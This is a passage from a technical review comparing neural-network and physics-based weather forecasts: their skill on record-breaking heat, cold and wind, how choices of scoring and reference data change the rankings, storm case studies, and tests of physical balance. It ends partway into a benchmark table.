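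The forecast with the lower average error is not necessarily the best one for a user to act on. Olivetti and colleagues (2026), cited by Messori and colleagues, compared the economic value of extreme temperature and wind forecasts from the neural model AIFS and the physical model HRES. They assumed that users pay for protection whenever a forecast warns of an extreme and suffer a loss when one arrives without warning. HRES was more valuable when protection was cheap because it caught more extremes, while AIFS was more valuable when protection was expensive because it gave fewer false alarms. The results also varied by location and between temperature and wind.

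In 2025, ECMWF ran a live competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. Entrants had to submit before the weather happened, so none could have trained on the observed outcomes. Guan and colleagues (2026) won for every variable and lead time, ahead of six weather centres and AIFS. Their entry statistically corrected the output of both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS, so the result does not support replacing the physics-based model at this range.

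### WeatherNext 3 and forecasts from raw observations

All the operational models above need a starting state from a physics-based system. WeatherNext 3 still needs two such analysis states, six hours apart, but depends on them less because it also takes in the twelve most recent hourly images from geostationary satellites. These images have 11 channels with information on water vapour, temperature and cloud. The model forecasts the images too, so their information can carry through a long rollout.

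Rasp and colleagues give the example of 14 UTC, when the newest satellite image is from 13 UTC but the newest analysis describes 06 UTC. The model uses the images from 08 to 13 UTC and takes the state of the atmosphere at 08 UTC from ECMWF's two-hour forecast, which starts from the 06 UTC analysis. It therefore relies on the physics-based model for both the starting state and a short forecast. The developers compared the hourly runs with the same model restricted to four runs a day. For rain, the hourly runs gained two to three hours of lead time, about as much as the fresher data would be expected to add.

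WeatherNext 3 also learns from station readings and can forecast temperature and humidity for any point, given its height and whether it is on land or sea. To test this, the developers kept 5% of the land stations out of training. At held-out airport stations and short lead times, the CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than the IFS ensemble's. The model's errors at stations it had trained on were only a few percent smaller, so it has not just memorised them. But the held-out stations are a random sample, and many will be close to a training station. The IFS ensemble forecasts were also corrected only for height. Weather services usually apply a fuller statistical correction, which Wessel and colleagues found gave a 14% improvement, so WeatherNext 3's advantage over the forecasts a service could issue is smaller than 40%.

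Live comparisons remove some of these doubts. Google compared the live versions of its own WeatherNext 3 and ECMWF's AIFS ENS from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on average for the upper air in the first week of the forecast, and its errors for temperature and humidity at stations were substantially lower. Part of its lead for surface variables on the grid comes from differences in interpolation and in the data treated as truth. The comparison also covers only six weeks of one summer. WeatherNext 3 is reported to rank first on Operational WeatherBench too, a live scoreboard run by Brightband rather than Google.

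The new ensemble forecasts cyclones better than WeatherNext 2. The gains are small but consistent for track and strength, and larger for the extent of strong winds one to three days ahead. Its forecasts of strength and extent have too little spread, which makes them overconfident. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network has overfitted the storm records, which are few compared with the weather data.

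Researchers are also working on models that start from observations alone, without an analysis, such as ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP. Most global models of this kind are not yet operational or have a coarser grid than physics-based models, according to Rasp and colleagues.

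## Statistics of record-breaking weather

People need forecasts most when the weather exceeds anything a place has prepared for, and in those cases a neural network has to extrapolate. In 2026, four research groups tested how well networks do this by collecting records from around the world, and they reached different conclusions.

### Records set in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, define a heat record as a temperature in a test year above the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Heat records can therefore occur in winter. Cold records are below the lowest temperature for that cell and month, and wind records are above the highest wind speed. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica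 at midnight and noon UTC in 2020. Heat and cold records would be about equally common in a stable climate, so having about five times as many heat records as cold records is a sign of warming. Still, only about one in 1,100 combinations of place and time was a heat record.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all forecast wind better. For record-breaking events alone, however, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

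The neural models underestimated the records, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. HRES had much smaller biases. The neural models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. Zhang and colleagues compare this behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble because they train on the same data. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (interviewed in Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

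In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues verified the neural models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. They therefore repeated the test with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis as the truth for every model. HRES was still ahead, even though GraphCast had an unfair advantage because its developers had fine-tuned the operational version on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

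### Scoring only the events that turned out extreme

The most common objection to this study is that it scores only events that turned out extreme, and so runs into the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution around it. A second forecaster always issues the long-term distribution, centred on 0. A third, the "extremist", knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives their average scores over all 10,000 cases, and over only the cases with outcomes in the highest 5%.

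| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-term distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's overall, but lower on the extreme cases. The problem remains when the forecasts are whole distributions, as the CRPS columns show.

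Selecting days by their outcome can also produce errors that grow with the margin by which the record is broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate their scores with a forecast that has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. If temperatures over many such days follow this distribution, the days above 40 °C average 41.3 °C, those above 42 °C average 42.5 °C, and those above 43 °C average 43.4 °C. A model that correctly forecasts the mean is therefore too low by an average of 0.3, 1.5 and 2.4 °C on these groups of days, even though its output has no upper limit. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a given forecast situation, raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall of an ideal mean forecast.

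However, this argument doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the correct distribution, it would also average 41 °C on those days, and its scatter would add to its error. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, such a draw would have a squared error of 2.12 + 0.67 = 2.79 on the extreme cases, which is worse than the perfect forecaster's mean. Smoothing explains why the neural models forecast too few records, since the perfect forecaster's mean exceeds the 5% threshold only about 0.2% of the time in the simulation. But HRES's smaller errors on the records must come from something else, such as better information about those events, a tendency to forecast extremes too often, or a choice of ground truth that favors it.

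An argument by Wessel and colleagues has the same difficulty. They found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble mean for more than 80% of the heat records of 2022, and they attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean. But a random ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time. HRES must therefore differ from the ensemble in some other way, and one possibility is its finer grid in 2022, which it shared with the analysis used as the truth.

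Lerch and colleagues also found that the extremist's advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, so that advantage should be weakest at short lead times, where HRES was furthest ahead.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and added two checks. In the first, they shifted every forecast up or down by a multiple of its usual variation, so that a smooth model could forecast as many records as a sharp one. When the models caught the same share of records, HRES gave fewer false alarms. In the second, they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES had smaller errors. That selection avoids the forecaster's dilemma but leaves far fewer cases.

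### Threshold-weighted scores

A fair score for records has to include the days on which the old record held, as the threshold-weighted CRPS does. This score is the part of the CRPS above a threshold, here the old record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applies it to recalibrated forecasts, and it works equally well for an ensemble. In the example above, the forecast with a mean of 41 °C gives an 84% chance of breaking the record of 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score is the integral of F² from 40 to 43 °C plus that of (1 − F)² above 43 °C, where F is the forecast probability of a given value or less. This comes to 1.45 °C. If the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the score is the integral of (1 − F)² above 40 °C, or 0.60 °C. This false-alarm penalty is the same for any temperature at or below 40 °C.

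Now add a rival that forecasts 43 °C, with the same spread, on both days.

| Forecast | Outcome 43 °C | Outcome 38 °C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 41 °C, spread 1 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Mean 43 °C, spread 1 °C | 0.23 | 2.44 | 1.34 |

On the record day alone, the rival's score is six times better. Over both days, its score is worse, because it gave a probability near 1 to a record that didn't happen.

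The Brier score is a simpler companion measure. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). The first forecast scores 0.03 on the 43 °C day and 0.71 on the 38 °C day. The score does not depend on by how much the record was broken.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS ranks the extremist forecaster last, at 0.575. The perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the one who always issues the long-term distribution scores 0.019, so detecting small differences on rare events takes a great many cases. Because the score ignores everything below the threshold, Van Velthoven and colleagues also report the ordinary CRPS.

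### Ensembles on the records of 2022

Leonardo Olivetti, who studies neural weather forecasts at Uppsala University and was not involved in Zhang and colleagues' work, told Tandon that their three models belong to an older generation. In October 2026, two groups published tests of newer models that produce ensemble forecasts.

Wessel and colleagues compared the operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with the IFS ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. All forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses, which also served as the truth for scoring. The study also defines records by ERA5 maxima for 1979–2017, but it uses a separate maximum for each hour of the day, so an unusually hot night can be a record. Zhang and colleagues used one maximum for all hours, so their heat records cluster where noon or midnight UTC falls in the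 warm part of the day, with few in South America, Southeast Asia or Australia.

Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Gains in the threshold-weighted CRPS were similar. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also more reliable, with records occurring 0.97 times as often as it predicted, compared with 1.48 times for the IFS ensemble. A standard statistical correction improved the IFS ensemble's Brier score by 14% but made it predict records too often.

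The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member was 39–45% for the IFS ensemble, 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. These shares are weaker evidence than the scores because they include only days on which a record fell, which favours ensembles that forecast too many records. The corrected IFS ensemble forecasts too many and had the lowest share, at 9–16%. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members to the IFS ensemble's 50, which gives it more chances to reach a high value. But the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS count false alarms, and they also favour the neural models.

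Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four neural ensembles on record heat, cold and wind, with forecasts two, five, seven and ten days ahead on a 1.5° grid. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, GenCast-mini and U-Cast (trained first on absolute error, then briefly on the CRPS). The study counted a value as a record if it went beyond the ERA5 extremes of 1979–2021. It also moved the threshold further out, in steps of the local standard deviation of the yearly extreme, to see whether the models remain skilful well past the record.

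When scored against ERA5 with the previous record as the threshold, all four neural models beat the IFS ensemble on temperature at every lead time. At two days, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, it was only 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold. On wind, three of the models were 16–19% better at two days, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. When the threshold was two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble on wind at ten days, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still ahead.

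For heat, the neural models' advantage grew as the threshold rose, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations for two-day forecasts. This is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks, because much of the advantage comes from errors in the IFS ensemble, which forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Also, only 28 combinations of grid cell and time were that hot in 2022, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave.

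Van Velthoven and colleagues also split each score into days when a record fell and days when it stood. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records at two days came from days when the record stood, because it raised fewer false alarms. On days when a record fell, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the IFS ensemble's (1.345 K against 1.305 K), and 18% worse on the 28 hottest cases. Those figures are subject to the forecaster's dilemma, but they mean that the better overall score does not prove that warnings were better on record-breaking days. The other three models improved on the IFS ensemble on record days as well, and all four did so for the most extreme cold.

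### How the choice of truth changes the ranking

ERA5 and the operational analysis often differ on whether a record was broken. On the grid that Wessel and colleagues used, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Much of the difference is in mountains and along coasts, where the finer grid of the operational analysis matters. The thresholds always come from ERA5 because no comparable operational archive goes back to 1979, so a steady offset between the two products can create or remove records without any change in the weather.

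To see how much this matters, Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the deterministic models and the year 2020. They used the records in ERA5 throughout and changed only the reference data against which they measured the errors. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts.

| Model | Heat (K), ERA5 | Heat (K), operational analysis | Cold (K), ERA5 | Cold (K), operational analysis | Wind (m/s), ERA5 | Wind (m/s), operational analysis |
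|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, HRES ranks worst when the models are scored against ERA5 and best when they are scored against the operational analysis. Neither comparison is fair, because HRES started from the operational analysis and the neural models started from ERA5. The same reversal appears in the errors over all days, so it has little to do with extremes. When each model is scored against its own analysis, as in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, HRES does best on heat, with an error of 0.87 K against 1.42 K for GraphCast.

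For wind records, by contrast, HRES had the smallest errors whichever products were used to select the records and to measure the errors, and also at lead times of five and ten days. Its advantage disappeared when Van Velthoven and colleagues measured errors against ERA5 and included only cases in which both models forecast a record. Even so, wind is the best-supported weakness of the deterministic neural models.

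The ensembles' results also depend on which dataset is used as truth. When scored against ERA5, the operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 lost most of their advantage on heat records, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. In 2020, however, an earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 and lost to it when scored against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022. Against the operational analysis, their three ERA5-based models mostly did worse than the IFS ensemble for temperatures near the heat record, and most of them did better only for temperatures further above it.

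Weather stations provide a less circular test than the analyses because no neural model trained directly on their data, though both analyses take that data in. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and defined each station's records from its own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. These advantages were smaller than those measured against the analysis. All the ensembles also missed more records at the stations, where 50–52% of records were above every member of the neural ensembles and 62–63% were above every member of the IFS ensemble.

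For deterministic models, the cleanest comparison is a parallel study summarised by Biegert and colleagues. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and HRES all started from the same analysis, which also served as the truth for the heat, cold and wind records of 2022. HRES performed best on days when a record was broken. When every model was recalibrated in the same way and all days were included, HRES was still best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. Its errors were mostly false alarms, while the neural models mostly missed records.

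These results are compatible. HRES often predicts the strength of a record more realistically than a single neural forecast does, while the best neural ensembles give better probabilities for record heat than the 2022 IFS ensemble did.

### Training years, test years and rain

A record in these studies is a value beyond the extremes of a fixed period, which may not match the years on which a model trained. Zhang and colleagues' records end in 2017, but the GraphCast version they tested on 2020 had also trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of the record heat in the test may have been less extreme than heat in its training data. GraphCast lost the comparison despite this advantage. In the test by Wessel and colleagues, the same gap favours the winner, WeatherNext 2, which had trained on data up to the end of 2021, while the records again end in 2017. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by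 extending the record period to 2021. But the training data for ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast end in 2019, and those for GenCast-mini in 2018, so these models had to extrapolate further than WeatherNext 2.

A global model may have been trained on weather from elsewhere that resembles a local record, as seems to have happened with the 2024 rain in Dubai. All the tests of records count local ones, so they measure whether a model can forecast weather that a place has never had. That is what the people who live there care about, but it only partly tests whether the model can extrapolate beyond all the weather in its training data.

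Each study covers one or two years. The year 2022 was the third in a row with La Niña, a cooling of the equatorial Pacific, and few heat records were set near the equator. A single large heatwave can produce thousands of neighbouring records, so the number of independent events is far smaller than the number of records. The IFS ensemble has also used a finer grid since 2022, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with the current version.

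Rainfall is the largest gap in this evidence. Zhang and colleagues left it out because of errors in ERA5's rainfall, and neither of the October studies included it. Biegert and colleagues partly tested it on 14,417 monthly records of 24-hour rainfall from 2020. After recalibration, GraphCast scored better than FuXi and HRES at every lead time, with its clearest advantage over HRES at short lead times. But the forecasts were scored against ERA5 rainfall on a coarse 1.5° grid, and the same outcomes were used for recalibration and scoring, so the test can hardly settle whether a neural model would warn of a flash flood.

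Messori and colleagues have little evidence for their conclusion that physics-based models still perform better on records. Only a handful of the 73 peer-reviewed papers they reviewed examined records, and they left out preprints, which excluded both October studies. They also note that the peer-reviewed literature largely lacks independent tests of neural ensembles.

### One summer forecast 7,424 times

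Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, estimated how much hotter that summer could have been by making 7,424 forecasts from each day between 1 June and 31 August. They used 29 copies of the spherical Fourier neural operator, each trained separately on ERA5 data up to 2016, and started each copy from 256 slightly different states. For each place and ensemble member, they took the summer's highest temperature from the ten-day-ahead forecasts.

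About 5.8% of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of the 50-member IFS ensemble, compared with 0.6% for the 7,424-member huge ensemble. If the real weather behaved like one more ensemble member, it would fall outside the range of 50 members at most about 4% of the time, and outside the range of 7,424 members about 0.03% of the time. By that standard, temperatures fell outside the huge ensemble's range more than twenty times too often, although Risser and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that it is a sound reference for the worst that could have happened.

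The usual alternative is to fit an extreme value distribution, a statistical curve for the largest values in a sample, to the 50 IFS members and extend it to the one-in-a-thousand level. On about 30% of land, the huge ensemble's one-in-a-thousand temperature was higher than the extrapolated value, typically by 1–3 °C. On 7% of land, including most of Greenland and parts of Russia, Alaska and eastern China, the huge ensemble's temperature was exceptionally unlikely under the fitted distribution.

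Some of this comes from the difference between the two models. A 58-member subset of the neural ensemble matched the IFS ensemble on only 22% of land, but on 97% once Risser and colleagues removed the difference between the ensembles' averages. Comparing the subset with the full neural ensemble isolates the effect of extrapolation. The curve fitted to the 58 members gave temperatures on average 0.25 °C lower than the full ensemble's, and its 95% uncertainty ranges contained the full ensemble's value on 92% of land. The extrapolation is therefore only somewhat too low and overconfident.

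Observations can test the probability a model assigns to an unprecedented temperature, though they cannot confirm the temperature itself. If the huge ensemble's one-in-a-thousand level is right, the real summer maximum should exceed it on about 0.1% of land. In 2023 it exceeded it on about 2%. Neighbouring places share heatwaves, so one summer could produce such a figure by chance, and a fair test would need many summers. The error also suggests that the ensemble underestimates the heat, so it is not evidence that the network produces impossible temperatures everywhere. For Greenland, Risser and colleagues compared the ensemble's extremes with records from weather stations on the ice and judged the extremes realistic.

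These checks give little indication of whether a single very hot ensemble member is physically plausible. The neural operator receives no information about the land surface, whereas the IFS includes a full land model. Dry soil contributed to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, because dry ground warms the air instead of evaporating water. The network might produce the same heat over wet ground, and counting temperatures would not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires examining the winds, pressure and humidity that accompany the heat.

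## Individual storms and tests of physical structure

Averages over thousands of forecasts don't show how a particular forecast went wrong. A forecast that brings a storm six hours late can have the same RMSE as one that makes the storm too weak, but the two errors call for different decisions. Case studies can distinguish such errors because they examine the winds, pressure, temperature and rain of a single event.

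One case is still poor evidence about which model is better. Researchers usually pick events that turned out extreme, which raises the forecaster's dilemma again, and forecasts of the same storm are not independent because they all depend on the same weather. The ranking can also change within an event. Pasche and colleagues (2025, reviewed by Messori and colleagues) found that in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather at short lead times but did worse than both on the sudden cooling after the peak.

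### A cold front, a flood and a windstorm

On 21–22 December 2022 a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States. Instruments on a tower at Akron, Colorado, recorded a temperature drop of 13.8 °C in ten seconds (Schumacher, Mazurek and colleagues, 2025, *A big chill*). Physics-based models predicted a strong front up to nine days ahead, but the forecast arrival time changed from run to run. Three to four days ahead, the neural models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly.

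The neural forecasts didn't contain the extreme temperature gradient. High-resolution physics-based forecasts had a sharp front, but it was somewhat weak and slow. A simulation on a 600 m grid improved the front's structure, but it still moved too slowly. No global model could have reproduced the temperature drop at Akron, because a front moving at 15 m/s covers only 150 m in ten seconds and a 0.25° cell is nearly 200 times wider. The tower reading therefore can't show whether the neural fronts were smoother than their grid required.

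Schumacher and colleagues speculate that the neural models had learned how fast fronts usually move. If so, the models timed this front well because it moved at a typical speed, and they would mistime an unusually slow one.

The July 2021 rainfall in Henan province, China, was a harder test. Zhengzhou received 201.9 mm in one hour on 20 July, a record for mainland China, and Wei et al. (2025) put the casualties at 380. Li and Zhao (2026, reviewed by Messori and colleagues) found that GraphCast and FuXi both forecast the large-scale causes: a strong area of high pressure over the western Pacific, Typhoon In-Fa, and moist air converging on the region. When started a few days beforehand, GraphCast also forecast the rain's development over time and its location more accurately than HRES.

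But GraphCast predicted too little rain, even in forecasts that started as the rain began, and HRES's total was closer. *MAUSAM* found a similar shortfall in heavy rain over India during the 2022 monsoon. Every neural model it tested produced too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too many with light or moderate rain.

In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) compared two forecasts of Windstorm Poly, which hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. Both forecasts used the same 2.5 km grid. One came from Bris, a neural model from the Norwegian weather service that has a fine grid over northern Europe and a coarse one elsewhere. The other came from MEPS, a physics-based system. Bris's developers trained it on 43 years of ERA5 and then on 3.3 years of regional analyses produced by MEPS.

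Six hours ahead, Bris put the storm's centre about 17 km from its position in the analysis, compared with 14 km for MEPS. Bris had the lower wind RMSE over the surrounding 1,100 km square, but it underestimated the strongest surface wind, which was 23.5 m/s in Bris, 26.1 m/s in MEPS and 26.4 m/s in the analysis. Choosing between the models by wind RMSE would therefore have favoured the one with the less accurate peak wind. Thirty hours ahead, Bris underestimated the strong winds south of the centre, about 1.5 km up, by at least 10 m/s.

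### Winter storms that the neural models forecast better

For high-impact winter storms on the US East Coast, by contrast, Spallone and Greybush (2026, also in the review by Messori and colleagues) found that neural models had up to 20–30% lower RMSE than physics-based ones. Seven to ten days ahead, the neural forecasts already contained the storms' conveyor belts, the broad streams of air that carry warmth and moisture through a storm.

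Results are more mixed for the cold wave that froze Texas in February 2021. Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES at several lead times. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Aurora matched NOAA's GFS one day ahead but fell increasingly behind it as the lead time grew to seven days. These results are compatible because the two studies used different neural models and different physics-based baselines.

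### Atmospheric rivers as objects

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that brings heavy rain where it meets land, especially mountains. Its strength is the integrated vapour transport (IVT), the moisture that the wind carries past a point, added up through the depth of the atmosphere:

IVT = (1/g) · | ∫ q **v** dp |

Here q is specific humidity, **v** the horizontal wind, p pressure and g the acceleration of gravity. A forecast can be scored by its IVT error at each grid point, or an algorithm can find connected regions that are strong, long and narrow enough to count as atmospheric rivers and compare those in the forecast with those in the analysis.

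RMSE and a detection algorithm can favour different forecasts. Suppose an atmospheric river four cells wide carries 300 kg of water vapour per metre per second and the air around it carries 100. A smooth forecast gives 240 in the river and 130 in the four cells on each side. A sharp forecast has the river at full strength but shifted sideways by two cells. Over these twelve cells, the smooth forecast has an RMSE of 42 and the sharp one 115. But an algorithm that requires at least 250, a commonly used threshold, detects the river in the sharp forecast and not in the smooth one.

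Real forecasts show the same conflict. Swenson and colleagues (2026) found that neural models predicted grid-point IVT and the rivers' location better than physics-based models did, but made the rivers too small, too weak and too smooth. Lopez-Marti and colleagues (2025) found that HRES was clearly better at detecting rivers, especially in the mid-latitudes and at short lead times, although the neural models' IVT errors were as low or lower. On the US West Coast, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that HRES detected rivers better than five neural models over the first four days. Aurora did well on the RMSE of individual variables but was the worst at detecting rivers.

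Messori and colleagues, who review all three studies, warn that many detection algorithms may favour HRES because they were designed for physics-based models and reanalyses. Lowering the detection threshold for models with smoother output would find more of their atmospheric rivers, but it wouldn't restore the missing moisture, and forecasters need to know how much moisture is coming.

### Wind and pressure

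Detection algorithms check the shape of a feature. Balance tests check whether different variables in a forecast fit together. Air pushed from high towards low pressure turns because the Earth rotates, and outside the tropics, over distances of a thousand kilometres or so, the two effects nearly cancel. The wind then blows along lines of equal height on a pressure surface. The wind that would balance exactly, called the geostrophic wind, is

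u_g = −(g/f) · ∂z/∂y  and  v_g = (g/f) · ∂z/∂x

where u_g is the eastward part, v_g the northward part, z the height of the pressure surface, and f = 2Ω sin(latitude), with Ω the Earth's rate of rotation. At 52°N, a surface that drops by 200 m over 1,000 km towards the north implies a west wind of 17 m/s.

The real wind differs slightly from this. The difference, called the ageostrophic wind, brings air together in some places and spreads it apart in others. This makes air rise or sink, and rising air produces cloud and rain. A realistic forecast therefore needs the right amount of imbalance.

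*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), an early test by an ECMWF scientist, found too little imbalance in Pangu-Weather's winds. The geostrophic winds weakened with lead time, and the ageostrophic winds weakened more. Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast vertical motion, so Bonavita calculated it for every model from the convergence of the horizontal winds. Over the sea, Pangu-Weather's vertical motions were about 40% weaker than those of the IFS run at ERA5's resolution and about 50% weaker than those of the operational IFS. The averages covered only a few days in September 2023.

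Bris had the opposite fault. Pasquini and colleagues compared its wind with its geostrophic wind 5.5 km up, only in places where the two should nearly match. The typical gap was larger than in MEPS or the analysis, and it grew with lead time, while the gap in MEPS stayed steady. The cause was fine-grained noise in every variable. The formula for the geostrophic wind divides a height difference by a distance, so a short distance magnifies small errors. At Dutch latitudes, a one-metre error in the height difference between neighbouring points 2.5 km apart changes the geostrophic wind by about 34 m/s. On a 28 km grid, the same error changes it by 3 m/s.

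Most of the imbalance disappeared when Pasquini and colleagues averaged each field over 32.5 km squares. They also fitted a smooth surface to the heights and tested the balance near the storm's centre, where the centrifugal force matters too. There Bris's winds and heights were consistent, and they weakened together as the lead time grew. So at larger scales, Bris's Poly was a coherent storm but too weak. At fine scales, its winds converged and spread apart erratically, with no relation to its vertical motion, which violates conservation of mass.

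### Energy, mass and temperature over ten days

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, ran nine such tests on archived ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. One group concerns energy at each spatial scale. Any wind field is a sum of waves, and the kinetic energy of those with k cycles around the globe is

E(k) = ½ Σₘ ( |û(k,m)|² + |v̂(k,m)|² )

where û and v̂ are the strengths of the individual waves in the eastward and northward wind. Kasteleyn and colleagues divide the forecast's E(k) by ERA5's. A model's effective resolution is the wavelength at which this ratio falls below one half and stays there for five successive values of k.

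The hydrostatic test uses the fact that warm air takes up more room than cold air. The thickness of the layer between two pressure surfaces should be

z₅₀₀ − z₈₅₀ = (R · T_v / g) · ln(850/500)

with R the gas constant for dry air and T_v the layer's average temperature, adjusted for moisture. One extra degree makes this layer about 16 m thicker.

Each imbalance in the table is the RMSE between the forecast's fields and the balance formula, minus the same RMSE for ERA5, so zero is ideal. I converted only the hydrostatic values, from geopotential units to metres.

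| Measure | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective resolution, 12 hours (km) | 112 | 269 | 320 | 315 | 334 |
| Effective resolution, 10 days (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Geostrophic imbalance, 12 hours (m/s) | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 4.9 |
| Geostrophic imbalance, 10 days (m/s) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 28.8 |
| Hydrostatic imbalance, 10 days (m) | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
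| Drift in water vapour over 10 days (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | – |

HRES and NeuralGCM keep their full resolution (315 km for this version of NeuralGCM) for ten days. GraphCast steadily loses detail, as expected of a network trained on squared error over long rollouts. Pangu-Weather, which takes steps of up to 24 hours, levels off near 500 km, in line with Bonavita's estimate of 500–700 km. FuXi loses energy at long wavelengths and gains it at the shortest. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect grid-scale noise, which would be consistent with an imbalance of nearly 29 m/s because short distances magnify the effect of noise.

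The neural models' hydrostatic errors are small. GraphCast's 2 m corresponds to about 0.13 °C in the layer's temperature, and the negative sign means that its smooth fields fit the formula more closely than ERA5 does. The gain or loss of water is more serious. At the rates in the table, GraphCast's atmosphere has nearly 2% too much vapour after ten days and Pangu-Weather's has nearly 3% too little. GraphCast also loses 0.003% of its dry air per day, which lowers surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa in ten days. A forecaster wouldn't notice this, but the loss would reach 11 hPa if it continued for a year.

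NeuralGCM does well on every test, but its near-perfect score for dry air mass is weak evidence because Kasteleyn and colleagues took its surface pressure from ERA5. Surface pressure determines almost all of the calculated mass. The choice of reference also affected the ranking of HRES, which placed behind Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM on how temperature falls with height until the researchers scored it against its own analysis.

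The two studies disagree about Pangu-Weather. Bonavita found too little ageostrophic wind, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues found too large an imbalance. Bonavita excluded latitudes within 20° of the equator, and Kasteleyn and colleagues excluded only those within 10°. This may explain the difference, because the Coriolis parameter f is small between 10° and 20°, so slight errors in height have large effects there.

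### Structure scores for 820 extreme events

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, ask how closely a forecast reproduces the physical structure of a real event. They collected 314 heatwaves, 106 cold spells, 275 episodes of heavy rain and 125 landfalling tropical cyclones from 2022–2025, without looking at any model's forecasts. From each forecast and from ERA5 they then calculated 25 quantities, such as the convergence of moisture or the warmth of a cyclone's core. The error E in each becomes a score

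100 · exp( −(E/S)² )

where S is a fixed tolerance for that quantity. A perfect match scores 100, and an error equal to S scores 37. For cyclones, they measure the structure around each storm's own centre, so a misplaced storm isn't penalised for its position.

| Model | Overall | Heat | Cold | Rain | Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 46.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 34.8 | 57.8 |
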